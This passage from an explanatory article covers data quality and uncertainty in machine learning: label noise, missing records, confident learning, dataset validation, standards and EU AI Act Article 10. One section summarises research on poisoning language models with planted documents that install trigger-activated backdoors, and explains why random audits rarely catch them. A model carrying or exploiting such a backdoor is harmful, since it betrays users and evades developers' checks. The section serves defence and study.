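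A hidden factor can also make a model too confident about some cases. If 50% of supplier A's bearings fail and 10% of supplier B's, the best prediction without knowing the supplier is 30%, with a variance of 0.21. The true variance is 0.25 for A's bearings and 0.09 for B's, so the model understates the uncertainty for A and overstates it for B. With numerical outcomes, a factor can change the uncertainty without changing the average. For example, two instruments may be equally accurate on average while one is much noisier. Ordinary training tends to ignore which instrument was used because that information doesn't improve the prediction, though it would improve the estimate of uncertainty.

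Leaving out a variable can reverse the apparent effect of another. Suppose a treatment lowers the death rate from 10% to 5% in mild cases and from 50% to 40% in severe ones. Doctors give it mostly to the severely ill, who make up 90% of treated patients and 10% of untreated ones. Overall, 36.5% of treated patients die, compared with 14% of untreated ones. A network with no data on severity will associate the treatment with a higher risk of death. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The network's predictions are right on average only while doctors keep choosing whom to treat in the same way.

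### Noisy inputs

For a noisy input, $Z$ is the true value and $X$ is the reading. If the reading contains no information about the outcome beyond what the true value provides, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid Z) \mid x\right] + \mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z] \mid x\right)$$

The first part is the average uncertainty with a perfect sensor, and the second is what the noise adds. Suppose a car's speed sensor reads 20 metres per second when the true speed is equally likely to be 19 or 21. The car needs 36 metres on average to stop from the lower speed and 44 from the higher. Differences in the road surface give the stopping distance a variance of 4 at either speed. The two averages are each 4 metres from their mean of 40, so the noise adds a variance of 16, for a total of 20. The noise therefore raises the typical error in the predicted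 stopping distance from 2 metres to about 4.5.

During training, noise in an input also weakens the relationship a network learns between that input and the outcome. In a simple straight-line model, if the random errors in the readings vary as much as the true values do, the learned slope is half the true one. Part of the lost effect shifts to related inputs with less noise. With enough noise, the network learns almost nothing from the input.

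The slope weakened by noise is right for predictions from equally noisy readings, but wrong if the manufacturer later installs a better sensor. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) therefore recommends that, when the goal is prediction, errors arise in the training data in much the same way as in the deployment data. Engineers can instead correct the model for the noise, but the correction is itself uncertain. Gruber and colleagues note that researchers have hardly studied how much correction is best for prediction.

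Engineers can also estimate how a defect in a single input affects a trained network's output. Krapf describes how to replace the doubtful value with a probability distribution. For an imprecise measurement, this is often a bell curve around the reading. For an old value, the distribution depends on how quickly such values go out of date, and for a missing value, engineers estimate it from the rest of the dataset. They then draw many values from the distribution and run the network on each. Suppose a network applies the brakes if the car ahead is less than 20 metres away, and the sensor reads 21 metres with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The network doesn't brake at that reading, but it would brake for about 31% of the distances drawn from the bell curve.

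### Wrong labels

When labels may be wrong, $Z$ is the true answer and $Y$ is the answer in the dataset. For a yes-or-no question, the network learns

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid x) = P(Z{=}1 \mid x) + P(Y{=}1, Z{=}0 \mid x) - P(Y{=}0, Z{=}1 \mid x)$$

When some labels are wrong, the network learns the true probability plus the share of false positives minus the share of false negatives. Suppose 2% of scans show a tumour, and labellers get 5% of scans wrong at random. Of 1,000 scans, 20 show a tumour. The labellers correctly mark 19 of these and miss one, but they also mark 49 of the 980 healthy scans. The dataset then contains 68 scans marked as showing a tumour, so the network learns a probability of 6.8%.

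Another million scans labelled in the same way would only bring the estimate closer to 6.8%, whether it comes from one network or an ensemble.

If $p$ is the true probability and $c$ is the share of each class that is mislabeled, the bias is $c(1-2p)$. It is zero when both classes are equally common, because the errors in the two directions cancel. When one class is rare, nearly all the errors come from the common class and add false examples to the rare one. The table shows the effect of a 5% error rate.

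| True probability | Learned probability | Learned ÷ true |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 23% | 1.15 |
| 2% | 6.8% | 3.4 |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 51 |

Gruber and colleagues give an example in which the true probability is 80% and 10% of the labels are wrong, so the network learns 74%. The errors in the two classes would cancel only if labellers got 40% of the rarer class wrong. In the tumour example, the errors cannot cancel, because even if the labellers missed every tumour, the 49 false alarms would put the learned probability at 4.9%, which is above the true probability.

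Random label errors do less harm to the ranking and classification of scans than to the probabilities themselves. If the error rate is the same for every scan and below 50%, scans with a higher true probability still get a higher learned one, and the more likely class remains the more likely class. A program that only sorts scans by urgency may therefore work well even if its outputs would badly mislead a doctor who read them as risks. Someone who knows the error rate can also correct the learned probability, here by calculating (6.8% − 5%) / 0.9 = 2%. For numerical labels, random errors that average out to zero don't bias the average prediction, but the network needs more examples to learn it.

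Researchers disagree about what kind of uncertainty label errors cause. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) treats label noise as aleatoric, and concludes that aleatoric uncertainty is never exactly zero because every dataset has some noisy labels. Gruber and colleagues count the bias from wrong labels as model uncertainty, which is epistemic. In the tumour example, the true variance is 0.020, but the network learns 0.063. An ensemble's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty would include the excess, even though careful relabelling would remove it.

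Experiments with deliberate label errors show that the aleatoric estimate can reflect mistakes that someone could have corrected. In one experiment, described in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers swapped up to half of the "cat" and "dog" labels in a standard set of small pictures. The main effects were a higher aleatoric estimate and lower accuracy.

*Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (2026) tries to identify how to fix the data behind an uncertain prediction. In one test, the training pictures of clothing had random labels for all the trousers and included no bags. A network should be uncertain about both, but the remedy is better labels for the trousers and more pictures for the bags. The paper compares an estimator that assumes equal noise everywhere with one that allows the noise to vary. Both gave high values for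 missing classes, but they differed on classes with random labels, which only the second is designed to detect. Comparing the two can suggest whether to clean labels or collect pictures.

### Who labelled what

Real label errors are spread unevenly. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides them by cause into those due to the difficulty of the item, the labeller's lasting tendencies, and momentary lapses from tiredness or distraction. The study used 500 pairs of sentences. Four people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had reviewed the answers two months later.

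Chew and colleagues first counted a label as wrong if it differed from the consensus. The standard deviation of the log-odds of an error was 0.74 between items, 0.30 between labellers and 0.22 between rounds. Ambiguity increased the odds of an error about ninefold, which for a typical labeller means an error rate of about 35% on ambiguous pairs and 6% on clear ones. However, they identified the ambiguous pairs from the labels themselves, so part of this relationship is circular.

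When a label was counted as wrong only if the person who gave it later rejected it, the standard deviation between items fell to 0.05 and the one between labellers rose to 1.19. The figures for differences between labellers are imprecise because there were only four, but the contrast suggests that the source of the errors depends on what counts as the truth. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reports that the method used to collect labels affects the performance of models trained on them.

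One person usually labels many items, so the labels are not independent. Survey statisticians estimate the loss of information with the factor $1 + (m-1)r$, where $m$ is the number of labels per person and $r$ is the correlation between labels by the same person. Suppose five people label 2,000 scans each and $r$ is 0.01. The factor is about 21, so for estimating the overall share of scans that show tumours, the 10,000 labels give about as much information as 480 independent ones.

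The labeller's identity may also go unrecorded, and Gruber and colleagues point out that including it in the model can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Estimating each person's labelling habits requires enough labels from that person, and is harder if people choose their own items. If the strictest labeller picks the blurriest scans, the data may not show whether strictness or blur made that person's labels different.

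Engineers often ask several people to label each item and keep only the majority's answer. A vote of six to four then produces the same label as a vote of ten to none. Suppose a scan is so unclear that 60% of qualified people would see a tumour in it. A panel of three will have a majority for "tumour" 65% of the time, and a panel of eleven 75% of the time. A network trained on majority labels will therefore learn to be more confident when the panels are larger, although the scans are no clearer.

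Majority voting works better for simple slips than for disagreements between experts. If an item has a clear answer and three people each independently get it right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97% of the time. When experts disagree about what an image shows, Gruber and colleagues recommend training on all the votes, and they cite research in which doing so represented the uncertainty better.

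### Missing records

Hospitals' records often have gaps, and much standard software discards every record with a missing value. Let $R=1$ mean that a record is complete. A network trained only on complete records learns

$$P(y \mid x, R{=}1) = \frac{P(R{=}1 \mid y, x)}{P(R{=}1 \mid x)}\, P(y \mid x)$$

The fraction compares how often records are complete for patients with outcome $y$ and for all patients with the same inputs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 similar patients are ill, and records are complete for 45% of the ill and 90% of the healthy. The complete records cover 45 ill and 810 healthy patients, so a network trained on them estimates the risk of illness at 5.3% instead of 10%. Of the 145 patients with incomplete records, 55 (38%) are ill, so the estimate is furthest off for this group.

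The gaps in the records also make the network understate the uncertainty. The variance is 0.09 among all the patients but only 0.05 among those with complete records. The random label errors in the tumour example had the opposite effect, making the network look less certain than it should be.

Discarding incomplete records does not bias the prediction if completeness is unrelated to the outcome among patients with the same inputs. For example, older patients can have less complete records, as long as age is an input and ill and healthy patients of the same age are equally likely to have complete records.

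Statisticians call data "missing at random" if the gaps depend only on recorded values. Gruber and colleagues show that this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding bias when a network is trained only on complete records. For example, if every diagnosis is recorded but blood tests are missing more often for ill patients, the data are "missing at random" because the gaps depend only on the diagnosis. A network trained on the complete records to predict diagnoses will still be biased.

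Engineers who know the completeness rates can correct the bias by giving some records more weight. In the example, each complete record of an ill patient would count as 1/0.45, or about 2.2 patients, and each record of a healthy one as about 1.1. This restores the true 10%. In practice, engineers usually have to estimate the rates.

The other common remedy is to fill the gaps with estimated values. When the outcome is used to estimate a missing input, that input can give the model information about the answer it is supposed to predict. A single estimate also hides the uncertainty about the missing value, so statisticians often fill each gap several times with different plausible values and compare the results.

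Missing values can raise epistemic uncertainty even when they don't bias the data. If each of 20 inputs is missing independently in 5% of the records, only 36% of the records are complete. Discarding the rest wastes data and leaves the epistemic uncertainty higher than it needs to be.

A very large dataset can still be badly wrong if some people are more likely to appear in it than others. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) illustrates this with surveys from the Covid pandemic. It uses an exact formula for the error of a survey of $n$ people from a population of $N$:

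$$\bar{Y}_n - \bar{Y}_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population. Suppose half of a population of 250 million have had a vaccine, and a survey reaches 250,000 people. The square root is about 32 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, so a correlation of 0.005 makes the estimate 8 percentage points too high. The usual margin of error for a random sample of that size is only 0.2 points.

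### When a learned relationship still holds

A relationship learned in training can fail in use even if the training data had no gaps or wrong labels. Gruber and colleagues compare the averaging formula $P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)P(z \mid x)$ in the two settings and identify three situations in which it gives the same result:

1. The training and deployment data arise in exactly the same way, as when engineers randomly split one dataset.
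2. Both parts of the formula stay the same. The inputs and the unrecorded factors affect the outcome as before, and each factor is as common as before among cases with the same input. The mix of inputs may change.
3. The unrecorded factors provide no information about the outcome beyond what the inputs contain, and the relationship between inputs and outcome is the same in both settings.

The second situation would arise with the bearings if the plant started buying 80% of them from supplier A. The true failure rate at the same vibration level would rise from 50% to 74%, but the network would still predict 50%. A detector for unfamiliar inputs would not flag the change, just as it would not flag the familiar sign whose meaning changed.

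Gruber and colleagues illustrate the third situation with a photographer who trains a network on photos of animals in European cities and zoos, then uses it on safari. Giraffes are much more common there, but the relationship between picture and label should hold, because people label the photos from the pictures alone and there is little reason to think they recognise a giraffe differently in Africa. The network may still recognise giraffes poorly if few appeared in the training photos, and it cannot have learned to recognise zebras if none did.

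Product reviews are less likely to meet the condition. A customer may give two stars partly because of a late delivery but not mention the delay in the text. The rating then depends on something missing from the network's input, and the relationship between text and stars can change when deliveries improve.

Labelling habits can also differ between organisations. Statistical institutes assign codes to people's jobs from short descriptions, using formal rules and unwritten customs. In a German study that Gruber and colleagues cite, experts from different institutes chose the same code for 57% of the jobs. Experts at the same institute agreed on 71% of the jobs at one institute and 84% at another. A network trained on one institute's codes learns that institute's customs, so another institute may count some of its predictions as errors.

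In principle, engineers could make a relationship hold everywhere by recording everything that affects the outcome. Gruber and colleagues admit that this is rarely possible, so an expert has to judge which factors matter and might change.

### Where errors enter

Survey researchers have long used the total survey error framework, a checklist of possible errors. It separates measurement errors, which make recorded values wrong, from representation errors, which make the recorded cases differ from the population of interest. *TED-On* (2019) describes the framework's main parts, and the table adds examples from a collection of chest scans.

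| Side | Where the error enters | In a survey | In a set of chest scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Validity | The question does not capture the idea | "Treated for pneumonia" stands in for "has pneumonia" |
| Measurement | Response | Someone misremembers | A labeller misreads a scan |
| Measurement | Processing | A clerk miscodes an answer | Software shrinks the scans until small spots disappear |
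| Representation | Coverage | The phone list omits some people | Small clinics contribute no scans |
| Representation | Sampling | The sample differs from the population by chance | The sample happens to include few cases of a rare disease |
| Representation | Nonresponse | Some people refuse to answer | Diagnoses are missing for patients who moved away |
| Representation | Adjustment | The weights are wrong | Engineers copy rare cases to balance the classes and make them look common |

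Several groups have extended the framework to machine learning. West and colleagues developed a version for all kinds of data as part of an online course. The University of Michigan's *What is data quality and how to enhance it in research* describes headings added to the framework, such as "data origin", which covers how each value came about. This heading matters for data not collected for research, such as hospital records. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2024) proposes adapting the original framework for government statisticians, whose machine learning work includes human labelling and choosing representative training data. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter argue in *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (2024) that AI researchers need knowledge of survey methodology because few have any training in data collection.

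The framework lists possible errors but does not measure them. Ordinary confidence intervals account only for sampling error. An ensemble trained on resampled data has a similar limit, because resampling cannot reveal that people are missing from the dataset or that its labels are consistently wrong.

The errors also need to be considered together because they can hide one another. In the earlier hospital example, 10% of patients are ill, but only 5.3% of those with complete records are. If staff also get 5% of the diagnoses in those records wrong at random, the share recorded as ill rises to 9.7%. This is close to the true 10% for all patients, but only about half of the patients recorded as ill really are. Correcting the diagnoses alone would return the share to 5.3%, while completing the records without correcting the diagnoses would raise it to 14%.

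## What must be checked while data are collected and a model is trained?

In the hospital example, two errors nearly cancelled out, so someone who checked only the finished dataset would probably have passed it. Engineers need to check the data after every step that changes them, because each step can add a defect and hide an earlier one.

Suppose a team collects pictures for the sign recogniser and deletes the blurred ones, most of which were taken in rain. The team then splits the remaining pictures at random into training and test data. The test data contain hardly any pictures taken in rain, so the test result doesn't reveal the problem. Next, the team mirrors some of the training pictures to get more examples. A mirrored "keep right" sign is a "keep left" sign, but the copy still has the old label. Both defects were introduced after the pictures arrived, so a check on arrival would have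 missed them.

### Data cascades

In *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) define a data cascade as a series of compounding events in which a problem with the data causes harm later on. In 2020 they held interviews of about 75 minutes each with 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who worked on high-stakes uses such as healthcare, farming and public safety. Of these practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45% had experienced two or more in a single project.

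The most common trigger, reported by 55%, was a difference between the physical world and the tidy training data, for example because wind had shifted a camera. These cascades could take two or three years to appear, usually after deployment. In addition, 43% described engineers making decisions about data without knowing enough about the field, such as which readings a doctor would discard. Conflicting rewards affected 32%, often because the people who collected the data had other work to do and gained little from collecting it carefully. Poor documentation between organisations affected 21%.

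The researchers found many of their interviewees through professional networks, so the 92% does not describe the whole industry. The interviews also could not reveal failures that nobody had traced back to the data. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how cascades happen than of how often they happen.

Five years later, *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers still rarely publish a systematic evaluation of their data and commonly treat a model's good performance as evidence of good data. That inference is weak because performance also depends on the network's design and training. Better data can even lower the score, for instance when engineers add rare and difficult cases that the system will encounter in use.

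### Collection

Provenance is the record of where each item came from, including the place, date and device, and of everything people have done to it since. It is easy to record during collection and often impossible to reconstruct later. For example, a team can remove a faulty camera's pictures only if it knows which ones that camera took. *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (Schwabe, Becker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset whose values someone has rescaled without documenting the change.

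It is harder to check whether the data cover the operating domain (the conditions in which people will use the system), because conditions combine. *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) describes a tool that counts the combinations. The paper's example sorts motorway pictures by weather (cloudy, rainy or sunny), time (day or night), lane (inner or outer), road shape (straight, left bend or right bend) and surface (dry or wet). That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations, of which six pictures cover at most 8.3%. Forty yes-or-no conditions would make about a trillion.

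The tool therefore also counts pairs of conditions, such as "rainy and night". The six pictures cover 32 of the example's 57 pairs. The tool also suggests which picture to take next. In this case, it suggests one from the inner lane on a dry right-hand bend on a cloudy night, which would cover seven more pairs. Engineers can exclude impossible pairs such as "sunny and night".

A perfect score would still be weak evidence of good coverage. One picture is enough to cover a pair of conditions, and a dataset can cover every pair without a picture that combines all three conditions of a wet bend at night. The weather list leaves out snow, so a dataset with no snowy pictures could score 100%. Counting combinations does not reduce ontological uncertainty, because the tool counts only conditions that someone has listed.

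Engineers can check a sensor by measuring the same thing twice or comparing its reading with that of a trusted instrument. Medical datasets often include neither repeated measurements nor reference readings, so Becker and colleagues suggest measuring how irregular the signal is as a rough substitute. They tested this on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 ten-second heart recordings from 18,885 patients. Average irregularity was 0.10 overall and 0.13 for the device with the highest average. That device may be noisier, but its recordings also had a different mix of diagnoses and ages, so the difference could come from the patients.

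A very clean signal isn't necessarily better. Schwabe and colleagues recommend comparing the noise in the training data with the noise expected in use.

For under-represented groups, a simple measure is the Hill number. One version of it is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of group $i$. It is 2 when a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, and 1 when it has only one sex. When Becker and colleagues deliberately selected 4,000 men and 1,000 women from the heart recordings, it fell from 2.00 to 1.47.

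A dataset can have enough examples of each group and each outcome overall but still lack an outcome within one group. For example, it might include many patients aged 20 to 40 and many ill patients, but no ill patients aged 20 to 40. A network trained on it could learn that people of that age are always healthy. The team therefore has to count the examples of each outcome within each group, as well as the total in each group.

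### Labelling

The usual first check on labels is to have two people label the same items independently and see how often they agree. The raw rate of agreement can be misleading when one answer is rare. Suppose two doctors each mark 50 of 1,000 scans as showing a tumour, but only 15 of these are the same scans. They still agree on 930 scans, or 93%, because most scans are clearly healthy. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

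$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that two people would reach by marking scans at random at the same rates. For the two doctors, $p_e$ is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so kappa is 0.26. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Agreement between labellers does not show that the labels are right. If the instructions wrongly describe a harmless shadow as a tumour, two careful doctors will make the same mistake. Teams therefore also have an expert recheck a random sample of labels. If the expert finds 20 errors in 400 labels, the error rate for the dataset is probably between 3% and 8%. Chew and colleagues found that errors vary between labellers and between items, so the sample should include enough labels from each person and each rare class to show where the errors are.

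Calculating agreement between labellers requires more than one label for at least some items, so repeat labelling has to be planned. PTB-XL allows up to two annotations per recording, but most recordings have only one, so Becker and colleagues had to leave the entry for label noise blank. If a second person had labelled a random tenth of the recordings, they could have made at least a rough estimate.

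### Confident learning

A network can help to find label errors when there is no second labeller. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2021) describe the most widely used method in *Confident Learning*. It compares each label with the prediction of a network that did not train on that item:

1. Divide the dataset into several parts, say five. Train a network on four of them and let it predict the classes in the fifth. Repeat this until every item has predicted probabilities from a network that never saw it.
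2. For each class, take all the items with that label and average the probability that the networks gave to that class. The average is the threshold for the class.
3. For each item, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there is one, treat it as the probable true class. If there are several, choose the most probable. If there are none, leave the item out of the count.
4. Count the items in a table with one row for each label and one column for each probable true class.
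5. Scale each row so that it adds up to the number of items with that label. This gives an estimate of how many labels of each kind are wrong.
6. Flag the items whose label and probable true class differ, then correct or remove them and train the final network.

Suppose 1,000 pictures are labelled "limit 30" and 500 are labelled "limit 80". The threshold is 85% for "limit 30" and 80% for "limit 80". A picture labelled "limit 30" with an 88% probability of "limit 80" is counted as probably showing a limit of 80. A picture with a 60% probability of "limit 80" and a 40% probability of "limit 30" reaches neither threshold, so it is left out.

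| Label | Probably 30 | Probably 80 | Left out | Scaled: 30 | Scaled: 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Limit 30" | 720 | 80 | 200 | 900 | 100 |
| "Limit 80" | 20 | 380 | 100 | 25 | 475 |

The method flags 100 pictures and estimates that 125 of the 1,500 labels, or 8.3%, are wrong. Each class has its own threshold because networks are often less confident about some classes than others. A single high threshold might leave out nearly all the pictures of a difficult class.

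The estimate assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, but people also mislabel blurred pictures more often than sharp ones. A consistent mistake is worse, because if every labeller gives a certain sign the same wrong name, the networks learn that name and the method flags nothing. The method can also flag correct labels on unusual pictures. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), people checked flagged labels from well-known test sets and found that only about half were wrong. The flags are best used as a list for people to check, since deleting every flagged picture could remove the few examples of a rare sign.

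### Before training

Simple automatic tests can catch inconsistent formatting and implausible values in a dataset. For example, they can flag a column for sex that contains both "m" and "male", or a five-year-old patient listed as 180 cm tall. A network would otherwise train on these errors without any warning.

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a programmer who introduces a bug that sets one of a network's inputs to −1 for some users. Nobody notices, because the network still makes predictions for these users, though less accurately. The records later become training data, and the next network learns from the false values. To prevent this, Breck and colleagues use a schema, a written description of the data that lists the expected columns, types and ranges. A program compares each new batch with the schema, and when they differ,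 an engineer decides whether to repair the data or update the schema.

A person has to make the decision because an odd value may be deliberate. PTB-XL, for example, records the oldest patients' age as 300 to protect their privacy, so the ages in the dataset have a range of 298 years. A range test will flag these values, but someone has to recognise them as a code. Otherwise, a network may treat them as real ages.

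Duplicates give some examples extra weight in training. They cause more trouble if copies end up in both the training and the test data, because the network can then score well by remembering the answers. Searching for identical records isn't enough to prevent this. Becker and colleagues found no duplicates in PTB-XL, but it has 2,952 more recordings than patients. If engineers split the recordings at random, some patients will be in both sets, and the network may recognise a patient's heartbeat instead of the disease. Engineers therefore have to keep each patient's recordings together. They should likewise split the sign recogniser's pictures by journey, since consecutive frames are nearly identical, and make mirrored or darkened copies only after the split.

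### During training and retraining

Engineers can also find errors during training, because a network usually learns correct and typical examples first. An item whose loss stays high for many rounds may have a wrong label. Engineers need to record the loss early, because a large network eventually memorises the wrong labels too, and their loss falls. A high loss can also mean that a correct example is difficult or rare, so a program that automatically deletes high-loss pictures may delete the wildlife warning signs that the network most needs to learn.

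Influence is a more specific measure. It estimates how the loss on a held-out example $t$ would change if engineers removed a training example $z$ and retrained the network:

$$\Delta L(t) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(t)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and $H$ is a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. A negative result means that removing $z$ would lower the loss on $t$, so $z$ may be harmful. Koh and Liang (2017) tested this in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* by switching a tenth of the labels on the emails used to train a spam filter. Checking the most influential emails first repaired the filter faster than checking random ones. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that the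 formula is less reliable for deep networks.

Whenever the team adds data and retrains, it should compare the new version of the dataset with the old one. With millions of records, a standard statistical test will flag even trivial differences, so Breck and colleagues instead measure the largest change in the share of any single value. If night pictures fall from 20% to 12% of the dataset, the change is 8 percentage points, which would trigger an alarm set at 5 points. The team cannot tell from this number whether the change is a mistake, because it may have added daytime pictures on purpose, or a camera may have stopped working after dark.

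It is also hard to change one property of a dataset without changing others. Becker and colleagues kept only the recordings from one device to see how their measurements would change. The Hill number for devices fell from 5.59 to 1.00, as expected, but the balance between diagnoses also worsened. If a network trained on the new version performed worse, the team could easily blame the wrong change.

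### Deliberate corruption

Someone may also damage a dataset on purpose, which is known as data poisoning. Schwabe and colleagues treat it as a data quality problem, alongside undocumented changes and unqualified labellers. Their definition covers any intentional falsification, including choosing patients to make a product look better than it is. The checks on provenance and labels used for random errors also apply here, but an attacker tries to avoid detection.

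Large language models are especially exposed to data poisoning because their training data include text from the public internet. An attacker can publish documents that teach a model a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a specific trigger. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

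In experiments by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a language model stayed nearly the same as the training dataset grew, so the share needed fell. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The share needed was roughly 40 times smaller for the largest dataset than for the smallest. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task.

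This makes planted documents hard to find by auditing a random sample of a large dataset. If an attacker has planted 100 documents and auditors read 10,000 at random, they have a 63% chance of seeing at least one planted document in a dataset of a million, but only a 1% chance in a dataset of 100 million. The auditors could estimate an ordinary error rate of 5% equally well in both datasets, because the precision of the estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. But to find a fixed number of planted documents, they would have to read more as the dataset grew. They would also have to recognise a poisoned document when they read it.

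An audit that finds an error rate close to zero is therefore no evidence that a large dataset is free of poisoned data. Developers can run automatic filters on every document, restrict which sources may contribute, and test the finished model for unexpected behaviour. Souly and colleagues call for more research on defences. A hospital with a few thousand scans is in a better position because its staff can check where each scan came from.

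### Frameworks, standards and law

Ready-made lists of checks include METRIC for medical data, the ISO/IEC 5259 series for data in general and ISO/PAS 8800 for cars. In the European Union, Article 10 of the AI Act sets legal requirements for data used for some AI systems. These four sources differ in how much they specify, but all leave people to decide what is good enough.

| | What to measure or examine | What people must decide |
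|---|---|---|
| METRIC | Errors in measurement and labels, age of the data, representativeness, informativeness, consistency | Which of these matter for the use, and what values are acceptable |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Characteristics such as accuracy, completeness, balance and similarity | Which measures to use, and their target values |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Whether datasets meet requirements derived from the car's safety requirements | Which gaps in the data could lead to harm, and how much evidence is enough |
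| Article 10 | Relevance, representativeness, errors, completeness, possible bias | What is "sufficient" or "possible" for the intended purpose |

METRIC comes from a systematic review in which Schwabe and colleagues screened 5,408 studies, kept 120 and found 461 different terms for aspects of data quality. They condensed these terms into 15 dimensions in five clusters. In an early version of the paper, they judged that about half of the dimensions could be assessed mostly with numbers, while a fifth needed mostly human inspection. They recommend starting with six: the variety of the data, their depth, the balance between classes, the importance of the recorded features, the consistency of distributions, and human error. This ranking is their estimate, and they note that researchers still need to measure how each dimension affects a network.

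The original framework included no measurements. Becker and colleagues, several of whom also worked on METRIC, reorganised it into 26 dimensions and added 60 metrics for the 14 dimensions suited to them. The other 12, including whether the data are relevant to the task, still depend mainly on judgement. For each of the 14, users choose metrics by following a decision tree, with questions such as whether a trusted reference measurement exists. This process selected 16 metrics for PTB-XL.

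Interpreting the metrics still takes judgement. Only 37% of the entries in PTB-XL's 26 descriptive columns are filled in, but many of those columns may not matter for the task. Becker and colleagues have no thresholds for a good or bad result, and they doubt that fixed ones can exist for all uses. For now, the metrics work best for comparing versions of the same dataset. Becker and colleagues advise teams to record which metrics they chose and why, so that an auditor can at least follow the reasoning.

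**ISO/IEC 5259** is a series of international standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning. The first four parts appeared in 2024 and a fifth in 2025. Part 1 explains the terms, and part 2 defines the measures, many of which are ratios, such as the share of items that have a label. Parts 3 to 5 cover management, the process from planning to disposal of the data, and oversight by an organisation's leaders. An organisation can follow the series and still have poor data if it sets easy targets.

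**ISO/PAS 8800** connects data to harm more directly. It describes a life cycle for datasets that runs from requirements and design to verification, validation and maintenance, and includes a safety analysis of what could go wrong with the data. For the sign recogniser, the team might start from the requirement that the car must not miss a stop sign at night, then work out how many night pictures of stop signs the dataset needs and check that it has them. The specification does not give that number, which depends on how often the car encounters such signs, what else in the car could prevent an accident, and how sure the manufacturer needs to be.

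### Article 10 and its new dates

For systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers to have practices that cover design choices, data collection and preparation, and bias. Developers must also state what the data are supposed to measure and identify gaps that would prevent compliance. These duties cover most of the steps from collection to training, but the law does not prescribe a particular test.

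The EU AI Act requires datasets to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible". The first draft of the law lacked this qualification, and the Commission's summary describes datasets as "free of errors". The data must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as complete as possible for the intended purpose, as Davenport (2025) explains in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. Davenport leads one of the groups working on European standards for the Act, which are meant to turn these requirements into something developers can check. Until the standards are ready, the appliedAI Institute's *Data quality* matches the requirements with technical checks, and warns that these also need organisational measures to be fully effective.

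Those standards are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the rules. Article 10 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety laws (Annex I). Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

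The rules also vary by product. Article 10 applies directly to high-risk medical devices. Cars are in Section B of Annex I, and most of the Act, including Article 10, does not apply directly to products in that section, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The EU is supposed to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future rules for cars. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into the same section, so Article 10 no longer directly covers a network that acts as a safety component in a factory machine. Even for medical devices, the Commission can limit the requirements where existing product law gives equal protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases.

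To find out whether a network works worse for an ethnic group, developers usually need to know which people in the test data belong to it, but data protection law restricts the use of such information. The original Article 10 made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. An amendment adds Article 4a, which extends the exception to other developers and to organisations that use AI systems. They may process sensitive data to find and correct bias if no other data will do, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

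## How can evaluation data mislead?

A team that has checked its training data must still judge the finished network by its score on test data, whose labels come from equally fallible people and programs. A wrong test label can make a correct prediction look like an error or hide a real error.

### Scoring against wrong labels

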